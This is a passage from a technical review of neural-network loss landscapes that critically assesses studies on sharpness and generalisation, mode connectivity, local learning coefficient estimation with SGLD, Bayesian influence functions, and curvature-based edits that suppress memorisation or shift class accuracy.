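| Largest rise over random steps scaled to each weight | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Noise unrelated to the gap would weaken these correlations but not reverse their sign. Rescaling is a more likely cause of the reversal. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and in networks with normalisation layers, smaller weights can mean higher curvature for the same function. The measure that scales its steps to the weights kept a positive sign, which fits this explanation. Nakai and colleagues also computed the largest eigenvalue on a single batch, which inflates it by an amount that varies with training, and this could also contribute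 to the reversal.

They also used the measures to choose the network with the smallest gap on corrupted images. On a scale from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst, one sharpness measure scored 0.13, validation accuracy 0.18 and random choice 0.39. That sharpness measure was clearly better than chance, but its uncertainty interval overlapped with that of validation accuracy.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used measures designed to withstand rescaling. They trained each network with ten seeds, using the same initial weights and data order for every training method. One method was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst nearby point as well as at the current weights. The table shows averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher values mean a sharper solution,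 even for the measure called Relative Flatness.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Data augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Data augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Accuracy rose with sharpness, the opposite of the usual claim, and the differences between the extremes are far larger than the variation between seeds. The pattern did not hold everywhere. On TinyImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while lowering the Fisher-Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, SAM with a very large radius gave the sharpest solution, with a norm of 14.8, but reached only 62.9% accuracy.

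Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that pooling such results can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Flatter solutions had smaller generalisation gaps among their unregularised networks, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM.

Confidence may explain part of the difference between the groups. The unregularised networks fitted essentially all their training images, while those with augmentation and SAM fitted about 98%. For a two-class model that gives the correct class a probability of $p$, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.0475 at 95% confidence to 0.0001 at 99.99%. A network can therefore look flat because it is extremely confident about its training data, whether or not it does well on new data.

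Another of their experiments held generalisation fixed. They trained small networks with 100 seeds to separate two rings of points, and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed.

Two other studies are more favourable to sharpness. Cheng and colleagues combined it with measures of model complexity and found strong explanatory power in many settings, though not all. Sharpness measured over larger steps often worked much better than the Hessian at the solution, and the step size usually mattered more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. The Hessian at the solution may not reflect a steep rise in the loss further away. For example, $0.01w^2+w^4$ has a curvature of only 0.02 at its minimum, compared with 1 for $\tfrac12w^2$. Yet one unit from the minimum, the first loss has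 risen by 1.01 and the second by only 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues report strong correlations for Rényi sharpness across several image networks. But they varied a parameter of the measure and plotted the version with the highest correlation, which favours versions that do well by chance. With 20 networks, the best of ten unrelated measures would have an expected Kendall coefficient of about 0.25. They also searched over the radius for two of the competing measures, which gave those measures some of the same advantage. A fair test would choose these settings on one set of networks and evaluate them on another.

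### Equal sharpness does not mean the same basin

Even a perfect predictor of generalisation might not identify basins. Without the ReLU, the two-weight network outputs $uv$ times the input for negative weights too. The table compares three zero-loss solutions that compute the same function.

| Pair of solutions | Largest eigenvalues | Barrier on the straight line | Barrier on the best path |
|---|---|---|---|
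| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) | 2 and 100.01 | 2.05 | 0 |

The first two solutions have identical Hessians but lie in different basins. Any path between them has to cross $u=0$, where the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. The second pair differs fiftyfold in sharpness, yet the curve $uv=1$ joins the two solutions without raising the loss. In larger networks, swapping two hidden neurons also moves the solution but leaves every Hessian eigenvalue unchanged.

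### Testing for a barrier

The loss barrier directly tests whether two solutions are connected, but noise can inflate it because it is a maximum. If a researcher measures ten points on a completely flat line with separate batches, and each loss is off by ±0.02, the apparent barrier is about 0.02. Using the same examples at every point removes most of this error, because the points then share it. Measuring too few points can miss a narrow peak and make the barrier look too low. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) calls two networks linearly connected if their barrier is below a noise threshold, rather than exactly zero.

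Noise during training can change the result itself. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that researchers measure this effect by training two copies of a network from the same starting weights, with different data order and augmentation, and computing the barrier between them. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier study in which copies trained from scratch ended in different minima, except for LeNet on MNIST, while copies that started from the same pretrained weights stayed connected. *The Butterfly Effect* cites evidence that training becomes stable after an early phase, and that larger batches, lower learning rates and learning-rate warm-up improve stability.

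A barrier between two runs is therefore weak evidence that a change in the data moved the network to another basin, because a different batch order might have done the same. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts* keeps the batch order and augmentation fixed to address this. Another control is to repeat training on unchanged data with different batch orders and measure the barriers between those runs.

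The choice of path matters just as much. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) found a high loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions but none on a curved path, and concluded that the solutions were in the same basin. A low-loss curve proves that two solutions are connected, but a search can fail to find one that exists. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths usually require either shared early training or aligned neurons.

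*BUMP* cites a study in which aligning the neurons removed the straight-line barrier, but a poor match can leave a barrier that a better one would remove. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) recounts that even after alignment, averaging the weights can make the neurons' activations vary too little. For example, if two matched activations each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75. Rescaling the activations can repair this, but it also changes the networks along the path, so a low barrier after rescaling does not show that the barrier on the original straight line was low.

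Sharpness can also vary along a path with a low loss barrier. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measures curvature along low-loss lines between networks that shared their early training, and argues that changes in curvature can create "entropic barriers". These barriers keep noisy training within part of a connected low-loss region and become relatively more important late in training. Two solutions can therefore pass the barrier test even though ordinary training would rarely move from one to the other.

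## Are sampling-based measures of a basin more reliable?

Most of a large network's Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero, and a zero eigenvalue does not show how far the weights can move before the loss rises. Sampling-based measures move the weights at random around a solution and record how the loss changes. They can detect rises that the Hessian misses and don't require inverting a matrix, but their results depend heavily on the sampler's settings.

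### Zero curvature and volume

The losses $x^2$ and $x^4$ both have their minimum at 0, where their curvatures are 2 and 0. The first loss is below $\epsilon$ for $|x|<\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the second for $|x|<\epsilon^{1/4}$. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces the width of the first region from 0.2 to 0.002 and that of the second from 0.63 to 0.063. A constant loss also has zero curvature, but its low-loss region doesn't shrink. The Hessian at the minimum is therefore the same for a direction in which the loss grows as $x^4$ and one that has no effect on the loss.

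With $d$ weights and no zero eigenvalues, the volume of the low-loss region is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$. A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero, and the formula breaks down. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give the general version:

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}\qquad\text{as }\epsilon\to0.$$

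The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that adds a slower correction. The LLC is 1/2 for $x^2$, 1/4 for $x^4$ and 0 for a constant.

Rescaling a network does not change its LLC. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, the loss is zero along the curve $uv=1$ and rises quadratically away from it. The LLC is therefore 1/2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, although their sharpness differs fiftyfold. It is also 1/2 at $(-1,-1)$, which lies in a different basin, so an equal LLC doesn't show that two solutions share a basin.

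### Estimating the coefficient

The usual estimator, from Edmund Lau and colleagues, avoids measuring volumes. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, set it out in full. It draws weights $w$ around the solution $w^\star$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-tL(w)-\tfrac\gamma2\|w-w^\star\|^2\right),$$

where $L$ is the average training loss, $t$ is an inverse temperature and $\gamma$ is the strength of a tether to the solution. A larger $t$ favours weights with a lower loss. The estimate is the average excess loss, multiplied by $t$:

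$$\hat\lambda=t\left(\mathbb E[L(w)]-L(w^\star)\right).$$

Without the tether, the draws for $x^2$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(2t)$. The average loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by $t$ gives an estimate of 1/2. For $x^4$, integration by parts gives an average loss of $1/(4t)$, so the estimate is 1/4.

For networks, researchers usually draw the weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeats

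$$w\leftarrow w-\frac\eta2\left[t\,\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w-w^\star)\right]+\sqrt\eta\,\xi.$$

Each step of size $\eta$ follows the gradient of a random batch $B$, pulls the weights back towards the solution and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$. The average loss over many steps replaces the expectation.

### How the settings bias the result

The table shows the usual errors for a chain that starts at a minimum.

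| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The chain hardly moves, so the estimate is too low | The chain spreads too far or diverges, usually making the estimate too high |
| Tether strength | The chain leaves the region of interest, with an error in either direction | The tether hides weak curvature, so the estimate is too low |
| Inverse temperature | The chain misses fine structure near the solution, with an error in either direction | Noise in the measured loss has a larger effect |
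| Chain length | The chain has not spread out fully, so the estimate is too low | Mainly costs computation, unless a weak tether lets the chain wander off |

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates exactly how step size affects the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate for $x^2$. The estimate is 0.526 instead of 0.5 if each step removes 10% of the distance to the minimum, and 0.556 if each step removes 20%. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that a very small step can freeze the chain and give an LLC estimate near zero.

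The tether has the same effect as damping. For a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$, a formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, becomes

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\gamma/t},$$

which is half the effective dimension at a damping of $\gamma/t$. In the earlier example with 100 weights, 10 with curvature 1 and 90 with curvature 0.01, the LLC is 50. The estimate is 27 when $\gamma/t$ is 0.01 and only 8.6 when it is 0.1, however many samples the chain draws.

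Temperature determines how much detail the estimate includes. The loss $0.01w^2+w^4$ has an LLC of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates near the minimum. Without a tether, exact sampling gives 0.49 at $t=10^6$ but 0.27 at $t=100$, where most samples are far enough from the minimum for the quartic term to dominate. Chen and Murfet argue that something similar happens in language models. They prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to sufficiently weak patterns in the data, so the estimates describe a simplified version of the data distribution.

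Chain length matters most in flat directions, where SGLD is slow for the same reason as LiSSA. If each step along a steep direction removes 10% of a displacement, the variance in that direction reaches 90% of its final value after about 11 steps. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, this takes about 1,150 steps. A larger step size would speed up the flat direction but could make the steep one unstable.

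Ji and colleagues ran chains of 160 steps on single attention heads in Pythia-1B, with a step size of 0.000025 and a tether strength of 0.012. At these settings, the added noise alone would move each weight by about 0.06, while the tether would take millions of steps to have much effect. These chains moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the tether was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the tether.

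In 90.5% of runs on heads and larger components, the average loss was still rising during the last 60 steps. Estimates from those steps alone were typically 1.9 times as large as estimates from the whole chain, but the two rankings of components had a median correlation of 0.994.

### Tests against known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. These networks can compute only what a single matrix can, but many combinations of weights give the same function, and mathematicians have derived their exact LLCs. They tested the most degenerate solutions, which have the lowest LLC, in networks with up to about 100 million weights, and more typical solutions in networks with up to about 10,000 weights.

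Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which scale the steps for each weight using its recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Their estimates also varied less, and they ranked pairs of networks correctly more often.

Bias also depended on the kind of solution. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, while the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at typical solutions. Errors may therefore not cancel when two networks are compared using the same settings.

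They then estimated the LLC of attention heads in a small transformer. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. Nobody knows the true LLC of these heads, so the evidence is that SGLD's estimates were inconsistent and RMSPropSGLD's were consistent.

The existing convergence proofs for SGLD don't cover these networks, because the proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the solution. When the gradient grows faster, the chain can diverge. With the loss $x^4$, for example, if each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient $4x^3$, a chain at $x = 3$ moves to −7.8 and then to 182. With $x^2$, the same rule would bring it steadily back towards 0.

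Deep linear networks are also an incomplete test because their LLC always equals half the codimension of the solution set (the number of parameters minus the set's dimension). This rule fails for $x^4$, whose only solution is a single point on a line. The rule would give 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. Accurate results on deep linear networks therefore don't show that a sampler can handle minima like this one.

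### Subtracting noise from the variance

The estimator needs the loss at the solution as a reference. Before training has finished, a chain can drift to a lower loss and produce a negative estimate, even though an LLC cannot be negative. Cai got an average of −3,161 for small MNIST networks after one epoch.

Toru Imai's formula, $t^2\operatorname{Var}[L(w)]$, uses the variance of the loss, so it doesn't need the reference. With exact sampling and no tether, it also gives 1/2 for $x^2$ and 1/4 for $x^4$. But if the sampler measures the loss on batches, the batch noise adds to the variance. In one of Cai's tests on $x^2$, each measurement had noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, each recorded loss averaged 64 measurements, and $t$ was 10,000. The noise added $10{,}000^2\times0.002^2/64=6.25$ to an estimate that should have been about 0.55.

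Cai measures this noise by evaluating the loss several times at the same weights, then subtracts it. In the test, this lowered the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58. The correction is unbiased for the weights the chain visited if the evaluations are independent of the chain's movements. It does not remove the noise in the batch gradients, which affects where the chain goes.

In five MNIST networks, the correction reversed the trend between epochs 40 and 100. The uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The table shows the corrected estimates for different tether widths (a wider tether is weaker).

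| Relative tether width | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 |

At epoch 40, the widest tether gave an estimate 13 times as large as the narrowest. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and width, so it was much more stable than the estimates' values. The rise may not reflect the shape of a basin, though, because a tether of width $h$ gives an estimate of $t^2h^2\|g\|^2$ even on a slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature. When Cai removed the linear part of the loss, the rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations.

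Cai therefore treats the tether width as part of what the estimate measures. Exact sampling does not remove this dependence in practice. For the loss $u^2v^2$, the LLC at the origin is 1/2, but with $t=10{,}000$ and a tether of width 2, exact sampling would give an average-loss estimate of 0.43. Reaching 0.49 at the same width would take a $t$ of about $10^{41}$. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, changing only the tether strength also shifted the estimate for a single trained model, in a log-linear pattern. The paper recommends keeping the settings constant when comparing LLC estimates.

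### Influence without an inverse Hessian

Bayesian influence functions use the same kind of sampling to attribute outputs to training data. Giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight changes the average of a quantity $m$ over the sampled weights at the rate

$$-\operatorname{Cov}\left(L(z,w),\,m(w)\right).$$

If $m$ is the loss on a query and it tends to rise and fall with the loss on the example, giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss.

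The two-weight example from the start of the report shows how a covariance can replace the inverse Hessian. Its curvatures are 9 and 1, so samples at $t=1$ have variance 1/9 along the steep direction and 1 along the flat one. For a query gradient of $(1,0)$, the training gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have covariances of 1/9 and 1 with the query, the same ninefold difference that the inverse Hessian gives. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* shows that, with a tether, the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence function. Further terms include the curvature of the two losses, which the ordinary formula ignores.

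The covariance still has sampling error. With 2,000 independent draws, the correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so weaker correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. Successive SGLD draws resemble each other, which makes the error larger.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared Bayesian influence with leave-one-out retraining. They trained a two-layer linear network to predict the features of animals and plants, then removed one item and retrained. Both methods showed similar changes in influence during training. "Dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while the network was separating animals from plants, but hurt later when it was separating mammals from birds. Removing an item for a short part of training had the largest effect when the item's Bayesian influence peaked.

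However, the correlation with retraining varied with the temperature, tether strength and step size, and the published comparison used the settings that correlated best. The reported agreement is therefore stronger than someone could expect without retraining results to tune against.

Tests on larger networks gave mixed results. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports an LDS that is similar to EK-FAC's and stable over a wide range of settings. For a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the LDS was lower than EK-FAC's, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sampling in language models. On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, but the paper did not check those scores by retraining.

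Susceptibilities extend the idea from single examples to changes in the data distribution. They use the covariance between a measured quantity and the change in loss that a small shift in the data would cause. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on grids in which filled cells formed a connected path from bottom to top. They predicted from susceptibilities that the model would learn this rule more easily from sparser grids. Retraining on data with more of these grids supported the direction of the prediction, but the test did not check its size.

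### What sampling changes

Sampling mostly replaces one set of estimation errors with another. It avoids inverting a noisy matrix, and its random error shrinks as the chain gets longer. But flat directions still take the longest to estimate, and a longer chain doesn't remove the errors caused by the step size, tether and temperature.

Sampling can also add little information beyond curvature. Ji and colleagues sampled the components of Pythia-1B only where the model's predictions on a bracket-matching task barely changed. Within that region, terms beyond curvature typically contributed 0.03% of the estimate, even at the largest inverse temperature they sampled. The estimate was almost entirely a count of directions with curvature above a threshold. Extending the calculation with the curvature spectrum showed that the count kept growing as the threshold fell, because the spectrum had no gap.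 Chains that left the region measured more than curvature, but they were sampling models whose predictions differed from the trained model's.

LLC estimates are therefore more useful for comparing components or checkpoints under fixed settings than for measuring a basin in absolute terms. Even comparisons need repeating at several step sizes and tether strengths, because the sampler's bias can differ between solutions.

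## Do curvature directions reveal how a model works?

Two studies interpret curvature directions and test their interpretations by editing the weights. Merullo and colleagues link the flat directions of a language model to memorised text. *Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) links the steepest directions of an image classifier to its classes. Both edits changed behaviour roughly as predicted, but they support weaker conclusions about the directions themselves.

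### Removing flat directions from a language model

For a weight matrix $W$, K-FAC uses one matrix for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. If $v$ is an eigenvector of the input matrix with eigenvalue $\mu$, and $u$ is an eigenvector of the gradient matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then the component $uv^\top$ has the same shape as $W$ and an estimated curvature of $\lambda\mu$. Its coefficient in $W$ is $u^\top Wv$.

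Merullo and colleagues rank the components by curvature, keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the slope eigenvalues are 3 and 1 and the input eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first alone makes up 60% of the total, so the edit removes the other three. They applied this edit to two weight matrices in each of three of OLMo-2 7B's 32 feed-forward layers.

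They expect memorised text to lie in flat directions because few examples use those directions. With 1,000 examples, a direction with curvature 100 for one example and 0 for the others has an average curvature of 0.1. A direction with curvature 1 for every example averages 1, so it looks steeper.

To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. A second test used the last eight tokens of historical quotations. They compared the edit with two others. One removes small singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no curvature estimate. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove.

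| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Flat K-FAC components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

After the K-FAC edit, the model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74% to 86% on facts it had to remember and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem it wrote out the correct steps but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. A general loss of quality does not explain the damage to arithmetic, because the BalancedSubnet edit raised perplexity slightly more and did less damage. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 67.5% before editing, 61.0% after BalancedSubnet and 44.7% after K-FAC.

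The evidence that curvature is the right way to find these components is weaker. Removing small singular values suppressed recitation about as well as the K-FAC edit in this model, though it was less effective on quotations in a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues did not report reasoning and maths results for the singular-value edit, so it might produce the same pattern. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. Both edits cut the share of memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the K-FAC edit recovered the correct label for 66.5% of those images and the singular-value edit for 58.9%.

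Merullo and colleagues also do not report a control edit that removed random components. This control matters because small drops in per-token accuracy can sharply reduce exact recitation. If an edit lowered the chance of each correct token to 95%, the model would get 48 in a row only 8.5% of the time. A random edit that raised perplexity as much as the K-FAC edit did might therefore suppress much of the recitation too. Allowing up to a quarter of the tokens to differ raised the K-FAC score only from 3.4% to 8.8%, but one early mistake can cause errors throughout the rest of a passage.

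The tests used held-out data. According to the paper, half of the memorised training passages were used to choose the settings and the other half to test them. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the company's own summary of the study, instead describes the test passages as ones that both methods had been trained on. The quotations are the cleaner test because they played no part in choosing the settings.

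### Does the sample change which directions look memorised?

Merullo and colleagues do not report repeating the edit with a different sample or sample size. Sampling noise is probably a minor problem here, because the two K-FAC matrices have only 4,096 and 11,008 rows in this model. If the 20 million tokens in the sample were independent and Gaussian, every eigenvalue of the larger matrix would be within about 5% of its true value.

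Tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so the real error is larger. If each 512-token passage counted as one example, the estimated eigenvalues could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.3 times the true ones. Errors that large would make the cutoff less precise, but they would rarely make a very steep direction look very flat, or the reverse.

The choice of data may matter more than the amount. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea in small image networks. It computed each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, which rules out errors from K-FAC. In one experiment, 500 images of random noise with random labels were added to CIFAR-10. Keeping only the top 45 of the first layer's 432 directions left accuracy on real images near its maximum, while the network gave the memorised label for fewer than 30% of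 the noise images. In the last layer, no cutoff separated memorisation of the noise images from accuracy on real ones.

In another experiment, they gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. When they computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labelled images only, the steep directions across the whole network favoured the true labels. When they used a sample of all the training images, these directions no longer separated true labels from wrong ones, although those in some individual layers still did. A larger sample of the same mixture would not help, because it would still estimate the Fisher matrix of the mixture rather than that of the correctly labelled images. Leaving out the mislabelled images also requires knowing which they are, which is much of what the method is meant to find.

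Two of their results also complicate the idea that each memorised example has its own direction. Mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed to steep and flat directions in the same proportions. Removing the nine steepest directions for a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so those images must share some directions.

Flat directions can also contain useful features that sampling noise has hidden. Bernstein and colleagues show that, in a linear model, the estimated eigenvectors mix useful features with uninformative ones when the useful features are too weak to pass the threshold for sample covariance matrices. Removing the flat directions therefore discards both.

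### Moving a classifier along its steepest directions

Vigna and Bontemps worked at the other end of the spectrum. They trained a ResNet-50 that classified 84.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 68.6% of the cats. Since a ten-class network usually has about nine outliers, they estimated the top nine eigenvectors of the Hessian, using 128 images and ten Lanczos steps. They then repeated three steps:

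1. Move the weights a short distance both ways along each eigenvector, and record how the accuracy of every class changes.
2. Find the combination of the nine directions that should help the weak classes most, with a predicted loss of at most one percentage point for any strong class.
3. Apply that combination and compute new eigenvectors at the new weights.

After eight successful rounds, the edit had mostly moved accuracy from strong classes to weak ones. Accuracy rose from 68.6% to 76.1% on cats and from 69.0% to 74.9% on dogs, but fell from 90.5% to 84.0% on horses. Overall accuracy was 84.7%.

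Vigna and Bontemps used 5,000 test images to choose the movements and measured these results on another 5,000. The second set has about 500 cats, so the gain is roughly 37 more cats classified correctly, which is hard to attribute to chance. Using a separate set mattered on CIFAR-100, where the edit reduced the spread in accuracy between classes by 6.2% on the images used to choose the movements, but by only 1.6% on the held-out images.

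### Are the nine directions stable?

Vigna and Bontemps also estimated the nine eigenvectors from 64, 128 and 256 images and compared them with estimates from 512 images. They compared individual vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, and the nine-dimensional subspaces by their principal angles. Principal angles measure how far one subspace tilts away from another, and they don't depend on which vectors are chosen to span each subspace.

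| Images | Top eigenvalue | Mean cosine, same rank | Mean cosine, best match | Mean angle between subspaces | Largest angle between subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 897.5 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 34.7° | 76.9° |
| 128 | 639.9 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 24.2° | 58.9° |
| 256 | 462.6 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 14.3° | 44.4° |
| 512 | 522.0 | – | – | – | – |

The top eigenvalue nearly halved as the number of images rose from 64 to 256. With the 128 images used for the edit, a typical eigenvector had a cosine of 0.64 with its best match, or a squared cosine of only about 0.4. Matching by rank gave lower cosines because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues swapped places.

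Vigna and Bontemps argue that the edit needs only a stable subspace. If two estimated eigenvectors are a rotated version of the true pair, a different combination of them produces exactly the same movement. The method also measures the effect of each estimated vector in every round, so the vectors don't have to stay the same. This is a good defence of the edit, but it doesn't justify labels for single vectors. Vigna and Bontemps describe the top eigenvector as helping cats, frogs and dogs at the expense of planes and horses, and a rotation within the subspace would change that description.

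The subspace was not very stable either. The largest angle was 58.9°, so one direction in the 128-image subspace had only 27% of its squared length inside the reference subspace. With 128 and 256 images, both the mean and the largest angle were smaller for the top six directions than for the top three, although Vigna and Bontemps call the top three the most stable group. The ninth direction is especially doubtful, because its eigenvalue was about 0 in one run with 128 images and about 56 in another.

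These comparisons also make the estimates look more stable than they are, because the 512 reference images include all the smaller samples. For the 256-image sample, the expected squared difference between its Hessian and the reference Hessian is a third of what it would be if the two samples shared no images.

As a control, Vigna and Bontemps moved the weights along a random direction outside the top subspace. No class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points, although the weights moved at least 12 times as far as in the edit. The size of the movement therefore can't explain the gain on cats. But a random direction among 23.6 million weights is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so this test would miss other directions that affect accuracy on cats.

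Another of their experiments suggests that such directions exist. They trained the edited network further, removing the part of each gradient that lay in the top nine directions, and accuracy on cats fell from 76.1% to 71.0%. They note that the top subspace rotates during training and that they updated it only once per epoch, so some of the change may have come from the new top directions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the information separating the classes is concentrated in nine directions.

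### What a successful intervention proves

Intervening along an estimated eigenvector can change a model's behaviour even when the estimate is poor. Suppose accuracy on cats depends only on movement along the true eigenvector $v$, and the estimate is $0.6v+0.8w$, where $w$ is perpendicular to $v$. The overlap is 0.36, but moving along the estimate still has 60% of the effect of moving the same distance along $v$. An effect on behaviour therefore shows that the estimated direction matters, but not that it is a true eigenvector.

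Moving along almost any direction has some effect, so it is useful to compare a claimed direction with random ones under the same conditions. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) includes a good example of this control, although it steers a diffusion model's generation process instead of editing weights. Steering in the claimed direction cut the share of memorised outputs from 51.6% to 7.6%, while steering by the same angle in a random direction left it at 50.8%.

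For Hessian Surgery, a matched control would repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best combination, on nine random directions outside the top subspace, with the movements scaled to raise the loss as much as the original ones did. For the memorisation study, the control would remove random components until perplexity rose as much as it did in the original experiment.

A direction can beat a random control and still explain less than other directions do. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) studied how a fine-tuned model recovers a task it has forgotten. A subspace built from the gradient and the Hessian did better than random directions in one test, but it contained only about 11% of the path that the weights took during recovery. The subspace spanned by the first ten steps of that path contained about 77%.

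Subspaces that contained more of the path did not always restore more performance. Training within a subspace that held 87% of the path raised accuracy by only 0.012, while training within one that held 15% raised it by 0.052, close to the 0.060 from unrestricted training. Similar geometry and similar effects on behaviour therefore need separate tests.

Even when an intervention succeeds, the components it targets can also be interpreted in more than one way. Merullo and colleagues associate flat K-FAC components with memorisation, but removing them also damaged arithmetic, and they acknowledge that some may contain precise, sophisticated structure. *CrispEdit* (2026) instead uses flat K-FAC components to add new information without harming existing abilities.

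The two uses are compatible if the movements differ in size. In a direction with curvature 0.01, a movement of 0.1 raises a quadratic loss by 0.00005, while a movement of 10 raises it by 0.5. A direction with low average curvature can also have a large effect on a rare task. It is therefore safer to describe such a direction as "flat on this dataset" than as "memorisation" or "safe to edit".

The table summarises which checks the two main studies made.

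| Check | Merullo and colleagues | Vigna and Bontemps |
|---|---|---|
| Directions estimated from separate samples | Not reported | Only samples that contain one another |
| Random-direction control | Not reported; compared with two other edits | Random movement outside the top subspace, without the search for a best combination |
| Repeated training seeds | Not reported; tested two sizes of language model and image models | One trained model for CIFAR-10 |
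| Held-out data | Yes, including quotations not used to choose settings | Yes, 5,000 test images |

### A test for any claimed direction

A stronger test would set aside part of the data, split the rest into two halves and follow six steps.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the directions separately on each half | Spurious directions that depend on a few examples |
| 2. Compare the subspaces as well as the single vectors | Mistaking a rotation among similar eigenvectors for a failure to replicate |
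| 3. Measure the curvature along the directions on the part set aside | Eigenvalues inflated by regression to the mean; with exact Hessian-vector products, also errors in K-FAC's eigenvalues |
| 4. Compare with a noise-only baseline | Outliers that sampling noise alone would produce |
| 5. Repeat on retrained models | Directions peculiar to one training run |
| 6. Intervene, with matched random directions and a range of held-out tasks | Directions with no special effect on behaviour, and labels that are wrong or too narrow |

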